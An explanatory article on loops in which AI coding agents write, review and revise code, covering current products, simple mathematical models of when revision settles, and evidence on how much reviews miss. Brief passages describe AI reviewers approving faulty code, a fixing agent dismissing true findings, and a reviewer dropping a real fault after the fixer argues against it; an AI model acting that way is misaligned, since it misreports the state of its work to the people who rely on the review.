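# AI coding agents and AI reviewers in a loop: when repeated revision settles, and when it does not

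## How an AI writer and an AI reviewer form a loop

An AI coding agent is a program in which a large language model reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished a programming task. These agents produce code faster than people can read it, and many software teams now have one agent review what another has written. The writing agent revises its code in response, the reviewing agent checks the revision, and the exchange can continue for many rounds without a person stepping in. Some exchanges settle quickly on good code, while others continue overnight or end with the reviewer approving code it should have rejected.

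The main reason to build such a loop is that there is too much code for people to read line by line. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the number of changes landing each day in the main code base rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September.

### The procedure that agents took over

AI coding agents work inside a procedure that programmers built for one another. A team keeps its code in a shared store called a repository. A *commit* is one saved set of edits, and a *diff* shows which lines were removed and added between two versions. A *pull request* is a proposed change to the shared code that waits for review before anyone merges it into the shared version. The author can push more commits to it while it waits. *Automated tests* are small programs that run the code on inputs for which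 the team already knows the right answers. A service called continuous integration (CI) runs the tests after each push, and many teams forbid merging while any of them fail. In *code review*, someone other than the author reads the diff, looks for mistakes and leaves comments.

An agent can fill any role in this procedure. The *writer* produces the initial code, the *reviewer* reads it and reports problems, and the *fixer* changes the code in response. The fixer is often the writer with new instructions. Each problem the reviewer reports is a *finding*, whether or not the problem is real, and a *false finding* reports a fault that the code does not have. A *blocking finding* must be resolved before the merge. A *nit* is a finding about something minor or optional, such as naming or style. A *round* is one review and the revision that follows it.

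### One round, step by step

Suppose the writer has changed how a website keeps its users logged in. It commits the work and pushes it to a pull request, and the push triggers a review. According to *Code Review*, Anthropic's manual for its own reviewer, several agents then read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of fault. A verification step checks every suspected fault against how the code actually behaves, to filter out false findings. The system then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines.

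The manual's sample output fits the login example. One finding is that renewing a session can collide with a logout and leave the old session open. It is labeled Important, which means the team should fix the bug before merging. Another finding, labeled Nit, is that a function silently returns zero when it receives malformed input. A third label, Pre-existing, marks bugs that were in the code base before the pull request.

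The fixer reads the comments, edits the session code, commits and pushes. The push starts another review if the team has set the reviewer to run after every push. The new review closes the comment threads on faults that are gone and looks for new faults, since a repair can cause a *regression*, where something that worked before the revision fails after it. Anthropic says a review takes 20 minutes and costs 15 to 25 dollars on average. At those averages, ten reviews take more than three hours and cost 150 to 250 dollars, not counting the fixer's work.

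Stripped of the product details, the whole process fits in a few lines:

```
code = writer(task)
history = nothing
repeat:
    findings = reviewer(code, history)     # what does it see? what does it remember?
    if finished(findings, history): stop   # what ends the loop?
    code = fixer(code, findings)           # which findings must it obey?
    history = history + findings
```

The comments mark the four places where designs differ, and each affects how long the loop runs. A reviewer that sees only the diff will miss a change that breaks some other file. A reviewer without memory of earlier rounds may repeat a point the fixer has already answered. If the fixer must act on every finding, it will edit working code to satisfy the false ones. The *stop rule*, the condition that ends the loop, can be a clean review, a set number of rounds, a spent budget, or a time limit such as a week.

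### From one model with three prompts to separate agents

Two papers from March 2023 described early versions of the loop. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model wrote a draft, criticised it under a second prompt, and rewrote it under a third. The model repeated the last two steps until the criticism contained a stop signal or it reached a fixed limit, which was at most four passes in the experiments. The rewriting prompt included all the earlier drafts and criticisms so that the model would not repeat its mistakes, but the criticising prompt included only the task and the newest draft.

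One task in Self-Refine was to make slow programs faster. Averaged over three models, the score rose from 22.0 for the first draft to 27.0 after one revision, then to 27.9 and 28.8, so nearly three quarters of the gain came from the first revision. On mathematics problems, the loop barely improved the answers. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94 percent of cases, so the rewriting step had no criticism to act on. The gain grew to five percent or more when an outside source could identify which answers were wrong. These results are for GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 and are not a guide to today's rates, but they show that a loop can improve code with shrinking returns, and that it can end early because the critic missed an error.

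*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divided the work among three models. An Actor attempted the task, an Evaluator scored the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model turned the score into written advice for the next try. The system usually kept only the last one to three pieces of advice, because the models of the time could take in only a limited amount of text. It stopped when the Evaluator judged the attempt correct. For programming tasks, the system wrote and ran its own unit tests, so the verdict did not rest only on a model's opinion of the code. However, a wrong test could end the loop while the code was still wrong. Reflexion solved 91 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, where GPT-4 had previously solved 80 percent.

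Other researchers gave the roles to separate agents. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei et al., 2025) describes three such systems. One has a programmer, a test designer and a test executor. Another arranges its roles like an assembly line, with standard operating procedures. In the third, agents talk in pairs through each stage of development. The survey also mentions work on self-repair that found only modest gains, limited by the model's ability to criticise its own code.

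By 2026 the practical question was who decides that the work is done. In *The Coming Loop*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) distinguishes two loops. In the inner loop, which every coding agent has, the model calls a tool, reads the result and calls the next one until it reports that it is finished. The outer loop is controlled by the harness, the program that runs the agent. The harness does not have to accept the model's report, and can continue the session, start a new one or send the task to another machine. A loop of writer and reviewer is an outer loop in which the harness acts on the review. Ronacher points out that the signal the harness acts on does not have to be objective, only useful enough to drive another iteration, so a loop can keep going on quite poor evidence.

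### What the current products do

Anthropic began offering its reviewer to customers in March 2026, first as a research preview (*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*). In November it added the `/ship` command to Claude Code, its coding agent, to handle nearly all the work that follows writing the code. According to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), the command commits any pending edits, pushes them and opens a pull request in the developer's name. It reviews the change, unless the hosted reviewer has already done so, and fixes the findings it judges valid. Then it watches the pull request for up to seven days, working on failing checks, conflicts with other people's changes and new review comments. It exits when somebody merges or closes the pull request.

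The agent that judges which criticisms are valid may be the one that wrote the code. Its discretion protects the code from false findings, but also lets it dismiss true ones. `/ship` likewise uses discretion with comments from other companies' review bots. It ignores them unless the developer names the bot, and then treats each comment as a claim to check against the code. The command will not commit pending edits to the files that set rules for the agents, including the reviewer's instructions, so a developer must commit those by hand. This makes it harder for the standard of review to weaken in the middle of a change.

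GitHub describes a comparable Copilot command that collects all the review threads on a pull request, works out the requested changes, applies them and pushes the result. The description includes no step for rejecting a finding. The small independent tool agent-reviews, according to its own description in *Break the bot review doom loop*, sorts the findings first. Its fixer repairs real faults, answers false findings with "Won't fix" and a reason, and asks the developer when uncertain.

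The products also end their loops in different ways. The agent-reviews tool stops after ten minutes without a new comment. That suits a fast reviewer, but a review from Anthropic's paid service takes 20 minutes on average and could arrive after the fixer has stopped. According to Anthropic's training material, some teams that use Claude have the fixer address comments and failing checks until all checks pass and only the code owner's approval is missing. `/ship` has a seven-day limit. The code can still be wrong when any of these conditions is met.

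Settings partly determine what the reviewer sees and how much of it reaches the fixer. Claude's local review command has an effort level. At low effort it shows only the most certain findings, and at higher levels it adds less certain ones, so an empty list is weaker evidence at low effort than at the maximum. On the Claude Code team, a second agent reads the diff in a fresh context, without the conversation in which the writer produced it. Teams can also give the hosted reviewer a file of instructions, `REVIEW.md`. Anthropic's manual suggests including a rule against posting new nits after the first review, to keep "a one-line fix from reaching round seven on style alone". The local command does not read that file, so the rule applies only to the hosted reviewer.

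The team also chooses whether findings block a merge. The hosted reviewer's findings never block one on their own, but a team can set up its CI to count the findings marked Important and block the merge based on that count. Wang says open findings do block merges on Anthropic's own Claude Code team.

Anthropic now sells an agent for each remaining role. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the suite that the company launched in beta together with `/ship`. Besides the reviewer, the suite includes PR Steward and Claude Approvals. PR Steward fixes pull requests for a whole team and explains each push in a comment, but it cannot approve or merge. Claude Approvals can approve routine changes under a policy that the team writes, though Anthropic advises most customers to run it in observe-only mode at first. With all of these agents switched on,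 Claude may write, review, repair and approve the same change.

### How common the practice is

The best available figure comes from a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, in which 47 percent of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code those agents wrote. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reported the results in November 2026. Of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe who took part, 325 completed the survey. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in another of its results, that 45 percent of respondents call review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

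Some teams certainly run loops without people, but nobody seems to have counted them, and the 47 percent figure does not measure their share. In the same survey, 82 percent said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before the merge, and 74 percent said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. If the same people answered the questions behind the 47 and 82 percent figures, at least 29 percent of them have both agents reviewing agents' code and human reviewers. The published figures also don't show how often a review leads to a revision and then another review.

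### Three ways it can go

A loop can settle into a state, usually called *convergence*, in which another round would report nothing that matters and change nothing. Anthropic's launch example, which Pogorelec retells, is a very easy case. A customer had misunderstood a page of documentation, and an agent opened a pull request to correct the page. The reviewer found no blocking issues, a documentation reviewer signed off, and the change was in the shared code that evening.

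InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request on the Claude Code team went through more than fifty review rounds overnight. The number of rounds alone isn't enough to identify the cause. The reviewer could be finding real faults a few at a time, it could be repeatedly reporting faults the code never had, or the fixer's repairs could keep breaking something else. Each case calls for a different remedy, but a limit on the number of rounds would simply stop the loop in all three.

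The loop can also stop with faults still in the code. Within the loop, this looks the same as settling, because the last review comes back clean in both cases. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), by a developer who blogs as paddo, describes 51 cases in which a different model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. In 29 of them (57 percent), the second model reported a serious bug. These figures come from one person's logs, and some of the second model's findings may have been false.

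## A simple model of when repeated revision ends

Each round of review and revision takes one version of the code and returns another, which the next round starts from. Mathematicians call a procedure that runs repeatedly on its own output a dynamical system. Dynamical systems theory has exact terms for how such a procedure can behave in the long run, and adding some elementary probability lets us calculate how many rounds to expect.

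### Fixed points, cycles and drift

*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) applies this view to bug-fixing. It treats a language model and its prompt as one function f that turns a code file into a revised file, so each version is f applied to the version before. A *fixed point* is a version that f returns unchanged. A *cycle* is a series of two or more versions that the loop repeats. *Drift* is the remaining case, in which the loop keeps producing versions it has not produced before.

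One of their cycles alternates between two ways for a program to calculate the length of a stretch of text that begins at position `k` and ends near position `l`. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, replaces `l - k + 1` with `l - k` in one round and puts `l - k + 1` back in the next. Both times, its written explanation supports the version that its edit removes.

If f involves no randomness and no memory of earlier versions, and the file stays below some fixed length, drift cannot last forever. Only finitely many files exist below that length, so the loop must eventually produce one of them a second time, and from then on it repeats itself exactly. This guarantee has little practical value for code because the number of possible files is so large, but in experiments on prose the repeats come early. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language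 Models*, had four models rephrase sentences fifty times, always taking the most probable next word. Most chains reached a fixed point or a short cycle within a few steps. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, kept swapping "begin" and "start" in the same short sentence.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so f gives a probability for each possible next version. The loop is then a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Randomness made the chains in Geng and colleagues' experiments run much longer before they repeated a sentence, but it doesn't reliably remove cycles. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 15 rounds of paraphrasing and found that each text resembled the one from two rounds earlier, even if they switched models or prompts along the way. They link this to reversibility,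 since a paraphrase of a paraphrase can easily be the original. The two edits to `l - k` are reversible in the same way. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) cites similar behaviour in repeated rewriting of code for readability, where some prompts made the code alternate between a few variants.

Randomness also makes a fixed point harder to define. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, asked GPT-5.5 to improve each of fifty research-paper abstracts ten times. At the default level of randomness, at least one round left 94 percent of the abstracts unchanged, yet the tenth round still altered 44 percent of them. The average size of an edit fell roughly exponentially, then levelled off at just under one percent of the text. Wu and colleagues therefore define a soft fixed point, where two successive rounds each change less than 2 percent of the characters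 and change the word count by less than 3 percent. That tolerance suits prose better than code, in which a few characters such as `+ 1` can decide whether a program works.

There is no mathematical guarantee that a writer and a critic will settle. An earlier version of the project behind *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) assumed that each revision is a contraction, an update that brings any two drafts closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeating a contraction always leads to a single fixed point, a draft that further revision leaves unchanged. The paper withdraws the claim because nobody has shown that language models have this property, and it proves only that a loop with a limit on its rounds stops by that limit. In its question-answering tests, the change between drafts shrank on average, but it shrank at every step in only about 5 percent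 of runs.

### Partial detection

Each of the four models below isolates one reason a loop can run long or end badly. The numbers in the worked examples are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose the code contains N real faults. In every round the reviewer spots each remaining fault with chance q, independently of the others, and the fixer repairs whatever the reviewer reports without breaking anything. A fault survives to round t if t−1 reviews have missed it, which happens with chance (1−q)^(t−1). Round t then finds it with chance q. So the average number of faults found in round t is

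```
N · q · (1−q)^(t−1)
```

and N·(1−q)^t remain afterwards. With an invented 20 faults and q = 0.3, the first five rounds find 6, 4.2, 2.9, 2.1 and 1.4 faults, and about 3.4 are left.

This loop is long because it keeps removing faults, and stopping after three rounds would leave almost seven in the code. Finding more faults per round is a better way to shorten it. Two independent reviewers, each with q = 0.3, would together catch 51 percent of the remaining faults in each round.

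The first two counts give an estimate of the total. The ratio 4.2/6 is 0.7, so q is 0.3 and N is 6/0.3, or 20. But real counts are small whole numbers, and small differences in them change the estimate a lot. Finding 6 faults and then 5 suggests a total of 36, while 6 and then 3 suggests 12. Software engineers have an older method, called capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between inspectors' findings. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) explains that when many faults were noticed by only one inspector, many more were probably missed by all of them, and that a team can use the estimate to decide whether to stop inspecting. The method needs at least four inspectors reading the same version, but a fixer in a loop removes each fault before anyone can find it again.

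The weakest assumption is that all faults are equally easy to spot. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) distinguishes capture-recapture models that make this assumption from ones that let the chance of detection vary by fault. If ten faults have q = 0.5 and the other ten have q = 0.1, the average is still 0.3 and the first round still finds 6, but the fifth finds fewer than one, and 6.2 faults remain instead of 3.4. The number found per round drops sooner because the easy faults are gone, so the loop looks closer to finished even though more faults remain.

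### Findings that breed findings

A repair can lead to new findings, either because it breaks something or because the new lines give the reviewer something else to criticise. Let each fix create R new findings on average. N initial findings then lead to N·R in the second round, N·R² in the third, and so on. The expected total is

```
N · (1 + R + R² + ...) = N / (1−R)     if R is below 1
```

and it grows without limit if R is 1 or more.

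Suppose the first round produces ten findings, a number invented for illustration. At R = 0.5, the rounds produce 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, for a total of 20. The total rises steeply as R approaches 1, and at R = 0.9 it is 100. At R = 1.1, each round produces more findings than the last. The tenth round produces about 24, which brings the running total to about 159.

Some runs end even when the average is infinite, because a few lucky repairs in a row can stop the loop. If the number of new findings per fix follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent rare events) with mean 1.1, a loop that starts with one finding has about an 82 percent chance of ending. With ten findings at the start, the chance is about 14 percent. A team could therefore see small pull requests settle and large ones keep running under the same settings.

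The remedy is to lower R, which can be done with narrower repairs and with tests that the fixer runs before it pushes. Anthropic's suggested rule against new nits after the first review also lowers R, without any change to the fixer. A more thorough reviewer would shorten a loop that runs long because each review misses some problems, but it can also push R above 1 because it finds more to report in every new line.

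### A reviewer that is rarely silent

Now suppose the code is already clean, but each review reports something anyway with chance f, and the fixer's responses do no harm. Let M be the average number of reviews until the first silent one. One review always takes place, and with chance f the wait starts over, so M = 1 + f·M. This gives

```
M = 1 / (1−f)
```

If f, the chance that a review raises an issue, is 0.9 (an invented value), a loop takes ten reviews on average to reach one that raises no issues, and 12 percent of loops will still not have reached one after twenty.

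f can be high even when the reviewer is not especially bad. Suppose ten agents each check the code for a different class of fault, and each produces a false finding 20 percent of the time (again an invented figure). The chance that at least one of them reports something is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent, so it takes more than nine reviews on average to get one with no findings. A verification step that cuts each agent's rate to 5 percent lowers f to 40 percent and the average number of reviews needed to 1.7. This loop needs such filtering because more rounds cannot improve code that has no faults, and in practice every needless edit could damage it.

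*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) applies the same mathematics to a model that works with a formal verifier, a program that checks mathematically whether code meets its specification. The process has four stages. If each attempt completes the current stage with probability δ, a stage takes 1/δ attempts on average and the whole process takes 4/δ. More than 90,000 simulated trials matched the formula closely. The simulations draw waiting times from the distribution the theorem assumes, so they confirm the arithmetic but are not evidence about how real models behave.

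The formula also assumes that each review is independent of the others. A reviewer with no randomness and no memory gives the same answer every time it reads the same file. If that answer is a false finding and the fixer declines to edit, the loop never ends.

### Repair and damage

The three models so far count findings. The fourth ignores them and follows whether the program is correct. The *repair rate* r is the share of faulty programs that a revision makes correct, and the *damage rate* d is the share of correct programs that it makes faulty. If a share p of programs is correct before a round, the share afterwards is

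```
p_next = p · (1−d) + (1−p) · r
```

This is a Markov chain with two states. The share stops changing when damage and repair balance, so p·d = (1−p)·r, which gives p = r/(r+d). Each round multiplies the distance from that value by 1−r−d, so the long-run share does not depend on the starting share.

With invented rates of r = 0.10 and d = 0.05, the limit is two thirds:

| Round | Correct, starting from 90% | Correct, starting from 40% |
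|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 40% |
| 1 | 86.5% | 44% |
| 5 | 77.0% | 54.8% |
| 20 | 67.6% | 65.6% |
| Limit | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Individual programs keep changing even after the share of correct programs settles. At the limit, each round repairs 3.3 percent of all programs and damages another 3.3 percent.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published this model in a different notation in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. Their "confidence level" is 1−d and their "critique score" is r. They estimated both from a single round, predicted the accuracy of the following rounds, and compared the prediction with five actual rounds for eight models on eight sets of tasks, including the HumanEval programming exercises. The predictions fitted the results well. When they set the initial accuracy of Llama3-8B to values from 0 to 100 percent, its accuracy always moved to the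 same final level. They call that level an upper bound, but a model that starts above it becomes less accurate.

Yang and colleagues also show that if a perfect checker protects every correct answer, d is zero and the share of correct answers approaches 100 percent, however small r is. Reducing damage is therefore the natural goal. Halving d raises the limit as much as doubling r, and a test suite that rejects harmful revisions lowers d directly. *CyberCorrect* (2026) describes the same damage in control engineering terms, as overshoot by a controller that corrects too much.

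Another round of revision is harder to justify when the agent writing the code is better. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, derive a related rule that a model should revise again only if r/d, the repair rate divided by the damage rate, is greater than p/(1−p), where p is the share of answers already correct. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, independently reaches the same condition and calculates how fast it tightens. When 75 percent of answers are correct, the repair rate must be more than 3 times the damage rate, and at 95 percent it must be more than 19 times. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) explains that a good model has many correct answers to spoil and few wrong ones to repair. Reitich illustrates this with an older test in which GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school mathematics problems correctly, but had only 183 right after one round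 of self-correction. That round must have spoiled at least eight correct answers, and it could have repaired at most nine wrong ones.

### Silence is not correctness

A silent review, meaning one with no findings, may be only weak evidence that the code is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two thirds of programs are correct and the rest have a single fault, which the reviewer spots with chance q = 0.3. The reviewer also produces false findings with chance f, equally often on both kinds of program. It is silent on a correct program with chance 1−f and on a faulty one with chance 0.7·(1−f). The factor 1−f cancels, so a silent review raises the chance that the program is correct from 67 to 74 percent, whatever f is. A higher f delays the first silent review, but only a higher q makes that review better evidence of correctness.

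Whether the code has stopped changing is a third, separate property. Wang-Lin and colleagues list fixed points in which the model reports a bug and then replaces a line with an identical line, or tries to edit a line that the file does not contain. The file stays the same although the reviewer still reports a bug. A harness that checks only whether the code has changed would count such a loop as settled.

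### One setting, several effects

In practice the four mechanisms occur together, and a setting that helps with one can make another worse. For example, telling the reviewer to report only findings it is sure of lowers f, so the reviewer stops reporting findings sooner. It probably lowers R too. But it also lowers q, so real faults stay in the code longer. Telling the reviewer to be thorough has the opposite effects.

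A record of the findings can help identify the cause. If the findings are real and concern lines that date from the first version, the reviewer is working through a backlog. If they cluster on lines the fixer has just written, R is the likely problem. If checking shows that they are wrong, f is too high. Damage may not appear in the findings, because the reviewer can miss a regression like any other fault, so measuring d requires tests or some other outside check.

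### Where the assumptions fail

All four models treat their rates as constants. Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates for Llama3-8B, but other models behave differently. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that DeepSeek corrected 20 percent of its errors in the first round and gained little after that, while GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving through the third round, to 68 and 61 percent. The paper attributes this to stronger models making fewer calculation errors and more mistakes in setting up a problem, which a second look rarely fixes. Repair rates can also fall through selection alone, because the programs that remain after the easy repairs are harder to fix.

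The rates also depend on what the fixer receives. When Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material that another model had written about the same task, it broke 100. Reitich concludes that r and d describe a particular step with particular inputs and tasks, not a model. A team that measures them on one kind of pull request can't assume they hold for another.

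The formulas for partial detection assume that each review is a new chance to find a fault, but a model that misses a fault because it misunderstands something will probably miss it again. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) formalizes this. It shows that when evaluations share a blind spot, repeating them adds only a bounded amount of information about whether the answer is correct, so growing confidence partly reflects the blind spot. If 3 of the 20 faults in the invented example fall in the reviewer's blind spot, q is zero for those faults. The reviewer eventually stops reporting faults while those three remain, and more rounds with the same reviewer will not find them.

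Memory changes the models more fundamentally. When a reviewer sees the earlier findings and replies, the next version depends on more than the present code, so the code alone is not a Markov chain. Including the history in the state restores the Markov property, much as Geng and colleagues include the choice of prompt when prompts alternate. But a history that keeps growing never returns to an earlier state, so the argument that a loop without randomness must eventually repeat itself no longer applies. In practice, memory can help or harm. A reviewer that remembers the exchange over `l - k` can notice that it is about to undo its own correction, and one that remembers a rejected false finding can stop raising it. But a reviewer can also drop a true finding because the fixer argued against it, and then the loop ends sooner with the fault still in the code.

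## Real faults found a few at a time

A loop can run for many rounds even if every finding is correct. This can happen when the reviewer catches only some of the faults each round and the fixer acts on every comment.

The Claude Code pull request with more than fifty review rounds is the best-documented example. Wang and two colleagues at Anthropic described it in an October 2026 post about the team's review process. Agents wrote and reviewed the code, and they were still going the next morning, when the pull request's owner stopped them. At the average pace Anthropic quotes to customers, fifty reviews would take almost 17 hours, so these were probably quicker than average.

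### How a nit keeps the loop alive

The team's explanation starts with nits. Suppose the reviewer's only comment is that a variable has a confusing name. A person who wants to merge would probably ignore the comment, which would end the review. An agent instructed to address comments renames the variable and pushes a new commit, which triggers a second review. That review finds something else, such as a network timeout that the code doesn't handle. The agent fixes the timeout and pushes again, which triggers a third review.

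Fixing the variable's name mattered mainly because it started another search of the same code, and each search can find things that earlier ones missed. The person who ignored the nit would have merged the code with the timeout bug still in it. So the agents' persistence has some value, but it is an inefficient way to get more opinions, and the code changes between one opinion and the next.

The cycle depends on several steps, and removing any one of them would end it. The fixer could ignore nits or save them for a single commit. The team could start reviews by hand instead of on every push. The reviewer could also check only the lines changed since its last review, but then it would never find the timeout if it had missed it the first time.

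### What "pre-existing" means

According to a Chinese-language report on the post, the team later analysed the issues the reviewer raised in later rounds. About 59 percent were already present at the first review, so the reviewer could have reported them then. The other 41 percent appeared afterwards, presumably in the fixer's own edits.

The 59 percent figure separates code that was present at the first review from code added later, so the earlier code includes the pull request's own new code. InfoQ describes the reviewer as having spent most of its effort on "pre-existing code", which could also mean code older than the pull request, as the label Pre-existing does in Anthropic's manual. Bugs in such code do come up. When Anthropic launched the reviewer, it gave the example of a latent fault in older code that a pull request happened to touch.

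"Pre-existing" most likely means present since the first version of the pull request, though the 59 percent may include some older faults. The remedy also supports this reading. The team made authors rethink their approach, which makes sense if the faults are in the author's own change. If the reviewer had mostly been flagging old code, the obvious fix would have been to tell it to ignore old code.

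The 59 percent figure shows only when the reviewer could first have raised these findings, not whether they were real faults. A finding about a line that was there from the start can still be false or trivial. The case that these were real rests on the team's account and on other research on incomplete reviews.

### How much one review misses

Even good reviewers miss most defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested review agents on pull requests with known defects, and the best systems caught about a third of the defects. Even if every further review caught a third of those left, about 30 percent would remain after three reviews and 9 percent after six.

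In the same benchmark, Gemini Code Assist, Google's reviewer, detected only 8 percent of the known defects, though 78 percent of its comments were useful. A loop with such a reviewer could go on for a long time while still producing mostly useful comments.

Reviews seem to miss more when there is more to find. In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 pull requests from open-source Python projects and listed the changes human reviewers had asked for in each. They then checked how many of those issues an automated reviewer running on Gemini 2.5 Pro identified. The last column below multiplies the detection rate they reported by the number of issues.

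| Issues in the pull request | Pull requests | Share of issues found | Issues found per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 | 38% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 139 | 24% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 56 | 16% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 17 | 12% | 0.47 |
| 5 or more | 22 | 9% | at least 0.44 |

The reviewer found about half an issue per review, almost regardless of how many issues the code contained. The precision figures imply that it also wrote about the same number of comments each time, only one or two. The simple formula for partial detection instead predicts fewer findings per review as issues are fixed. At half an issue per review, clearing ten issues would take around twenty reviews, and the rate of findings would not indicate how many were left.

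This evidence is limited. It comes from one table, only 39 of the pull requests had four or more issues, and the model is from 2025. Those pull requests may also have contained more matters of taste, which this reviewer was bad at spotting. Still, a reviewer that writes a short list of issues whatever the state of the code would return a few every round, which would keep the loop going.

### Reviewing the same code twice

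Because a model's output is partly random, two reviews of the same code can examine different parts of it. If the model first looks for a fault in the login code, it opens the files that code uses and may never look closely at the payment code. Another run can start elsewhere. Researchers can measure this effect only by reviewing the same code repeatedly without changing it, which a normal loop never does.

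Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, did this with a security scanner they built at IBM. They ran it ten times on one old version of Pillow, a Python library for handling images. In every run, ordinary software first picked out the same 8,115 suspicious places, and then agents using the small model gpt-5-mini judged each one. Each run reported a similar number of findings, from 125 to 147, but not the same ones. Together the ten runs reported 243 different places, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. A second run added 32 new findings on average, and a third added 18. A statistical estimate from the overlaps put the total that this scanner would ever report at about 302 places, so even ten runs had probably not reported them all.

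In nearly 98 percent of the cases where one run reported a finding and another did not, the agent in the second run had examined the place and judged it harmless. The scanner handed out its work in batches, and when the verdict on one place in a batch changed between runs, the verdicts on its neighbours tended to change too, apparently because a single line of reasoning settled several places at once. In a review loop, a reviewer can therefore read the faulty line and still wrongly judge it harmless, and a fresh attempt may reach a different verdict.

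Most of the 243 findings are unconfirmed, because the experiment stopped before the stage that tries to trigger each fault. But the Pillow developers later disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities in that version, and five of them were in places the agents had judged. A typical run reported one of the five, while the ten runs together reported four. The other 16 never reached the agents, mostly because the scanner's rules did not cover them, so more runs would not have found them.

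Two other experiments had different results on whether true findings vary from run to run. *SWR-Bench* contains about 950 issues, and most of the models Zeng and colleagues tested found well over a hundred in one pass. Yet five runs of the same model had only 27 correctly identified issues in common. True findings were much more stable in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026). Several models each scanned the same JavaScript code five times, and the study compared their reports with those of Snyk Code, a commercial security scanner. Of the 158 findings that matched the scanner's, 85 percent appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that did not match, half appeared only once and 14 percent appeared in all five.

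Snyk's result may not hold for code review in general. If it did, a finding that first appears in round nine would usually be noise. But Snyk's list of true faults came from a scanner, and the patterns a scanner recognises are probably also the easiest for a model to recognise every time. Some of the unmatched reports may be real faults that the scanner missed. The list in *SWR-Bench* came from people, and much of it concerned better ways to write working code, on which even people disagree. Models probably find faults that need some thought, like the unhandled timeout, less consistently than those on Snyk's list but more consistently than those in *SWR-Bench*.

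Repetition still gives a rough clue to which late findings deserve attention. In the Pillow experiment, 73 percent of the findings that rested on several separate judgments within one run appeared in all ten runs, compared with 16 percent of those that rested on a single judgment. This suggests that findings with several judgments behind them are more stable, though they may still be wrong.

Overall verdicts also vary, which matters if a loop runs until it gets a good one. *VeeReview* (2026), a study of pull requests written by agents, had a model judge score 19 pull requests three times each under identical conditions. Only five received the same overall score all three times. Ahmed (2026) describes a similar but informal result in *This Loop Keeps Finding Bugs My AI Swears Don't Exist*. He gave one software plan to three sessions of the same model. One called it clean, one found five gaps,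 and the third raised three issues that the others had not.

### Some late findings are serious

The argument for letting a loop continue is that the next finding may be important. The developer paddo sets no limit on rounds, and in one of his pull requests, for a project called FameCake, round after round of review found more bugs in the handling of refunds. He thinks many of them were real, though earlier repairs may have caused some.

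In his wider records, a second model reviewed changes that Claude had already passed and found faults that few teams would want to ship. One counted a refund twice if the payment service timed out. Another let one user read another user's files. OpenAI's Codex and xAI's Grok found the refund bug independently, which makes a false alarm less likely. Claude judged about a quarter of the second model's findings to be wrong and discarded them.

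He says himself that these numbers are rough. The FameCake pull request alone accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug. He ran Claude's reviews at medium effort, and in some cases new commits landed between the two reviews, so the second model reviewed code that Claude had never seen. The records are good evidence that serious bugs can survive a review by a capable model, but weak evidence of how often that happens. They are even weaker evidence of what a tenth round with the same reviewer would find, because his second reviews came from a different model.

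Switching reviewers may catch more defects than another round with the same one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that one review by the writer's own model and one by a different model together caught more defects than two reviews by the writer's model. The second model had to be strong; lightweight models from other families did no better than the writer's model reviewing its own work.

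If most of the faults found in later rounds were already in the first version, a team can instead run several reviews of that version in parallel, merge the results, and give the fixer one list. When Zeng and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, merging ten reviews raised the share of issues found from 14 to 30 percent, although most of the overall improvement had come by the fifth review. The reviews took about 39 seconds regardless of how many ran at once, and merging ten took another 24 seconds. Each extra review still adds to the cost, but the code doesn't change between reviews, so the fixer can't introduce new faults during the search.

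### The three-round cap

Anthropic's team limited review to three rounds, after which the reviewer stops and asks the author to rethink the approach. According to the Chinese-language report, the average number of rounds per pull request fell from 2.08 to 1.32, and the share of pull requests that needed five or more fell from about 9 percent to under 2 percent. Since some still reach five, the cap can't be absolute. Perhaps the count restarts when a pull request is reworked.

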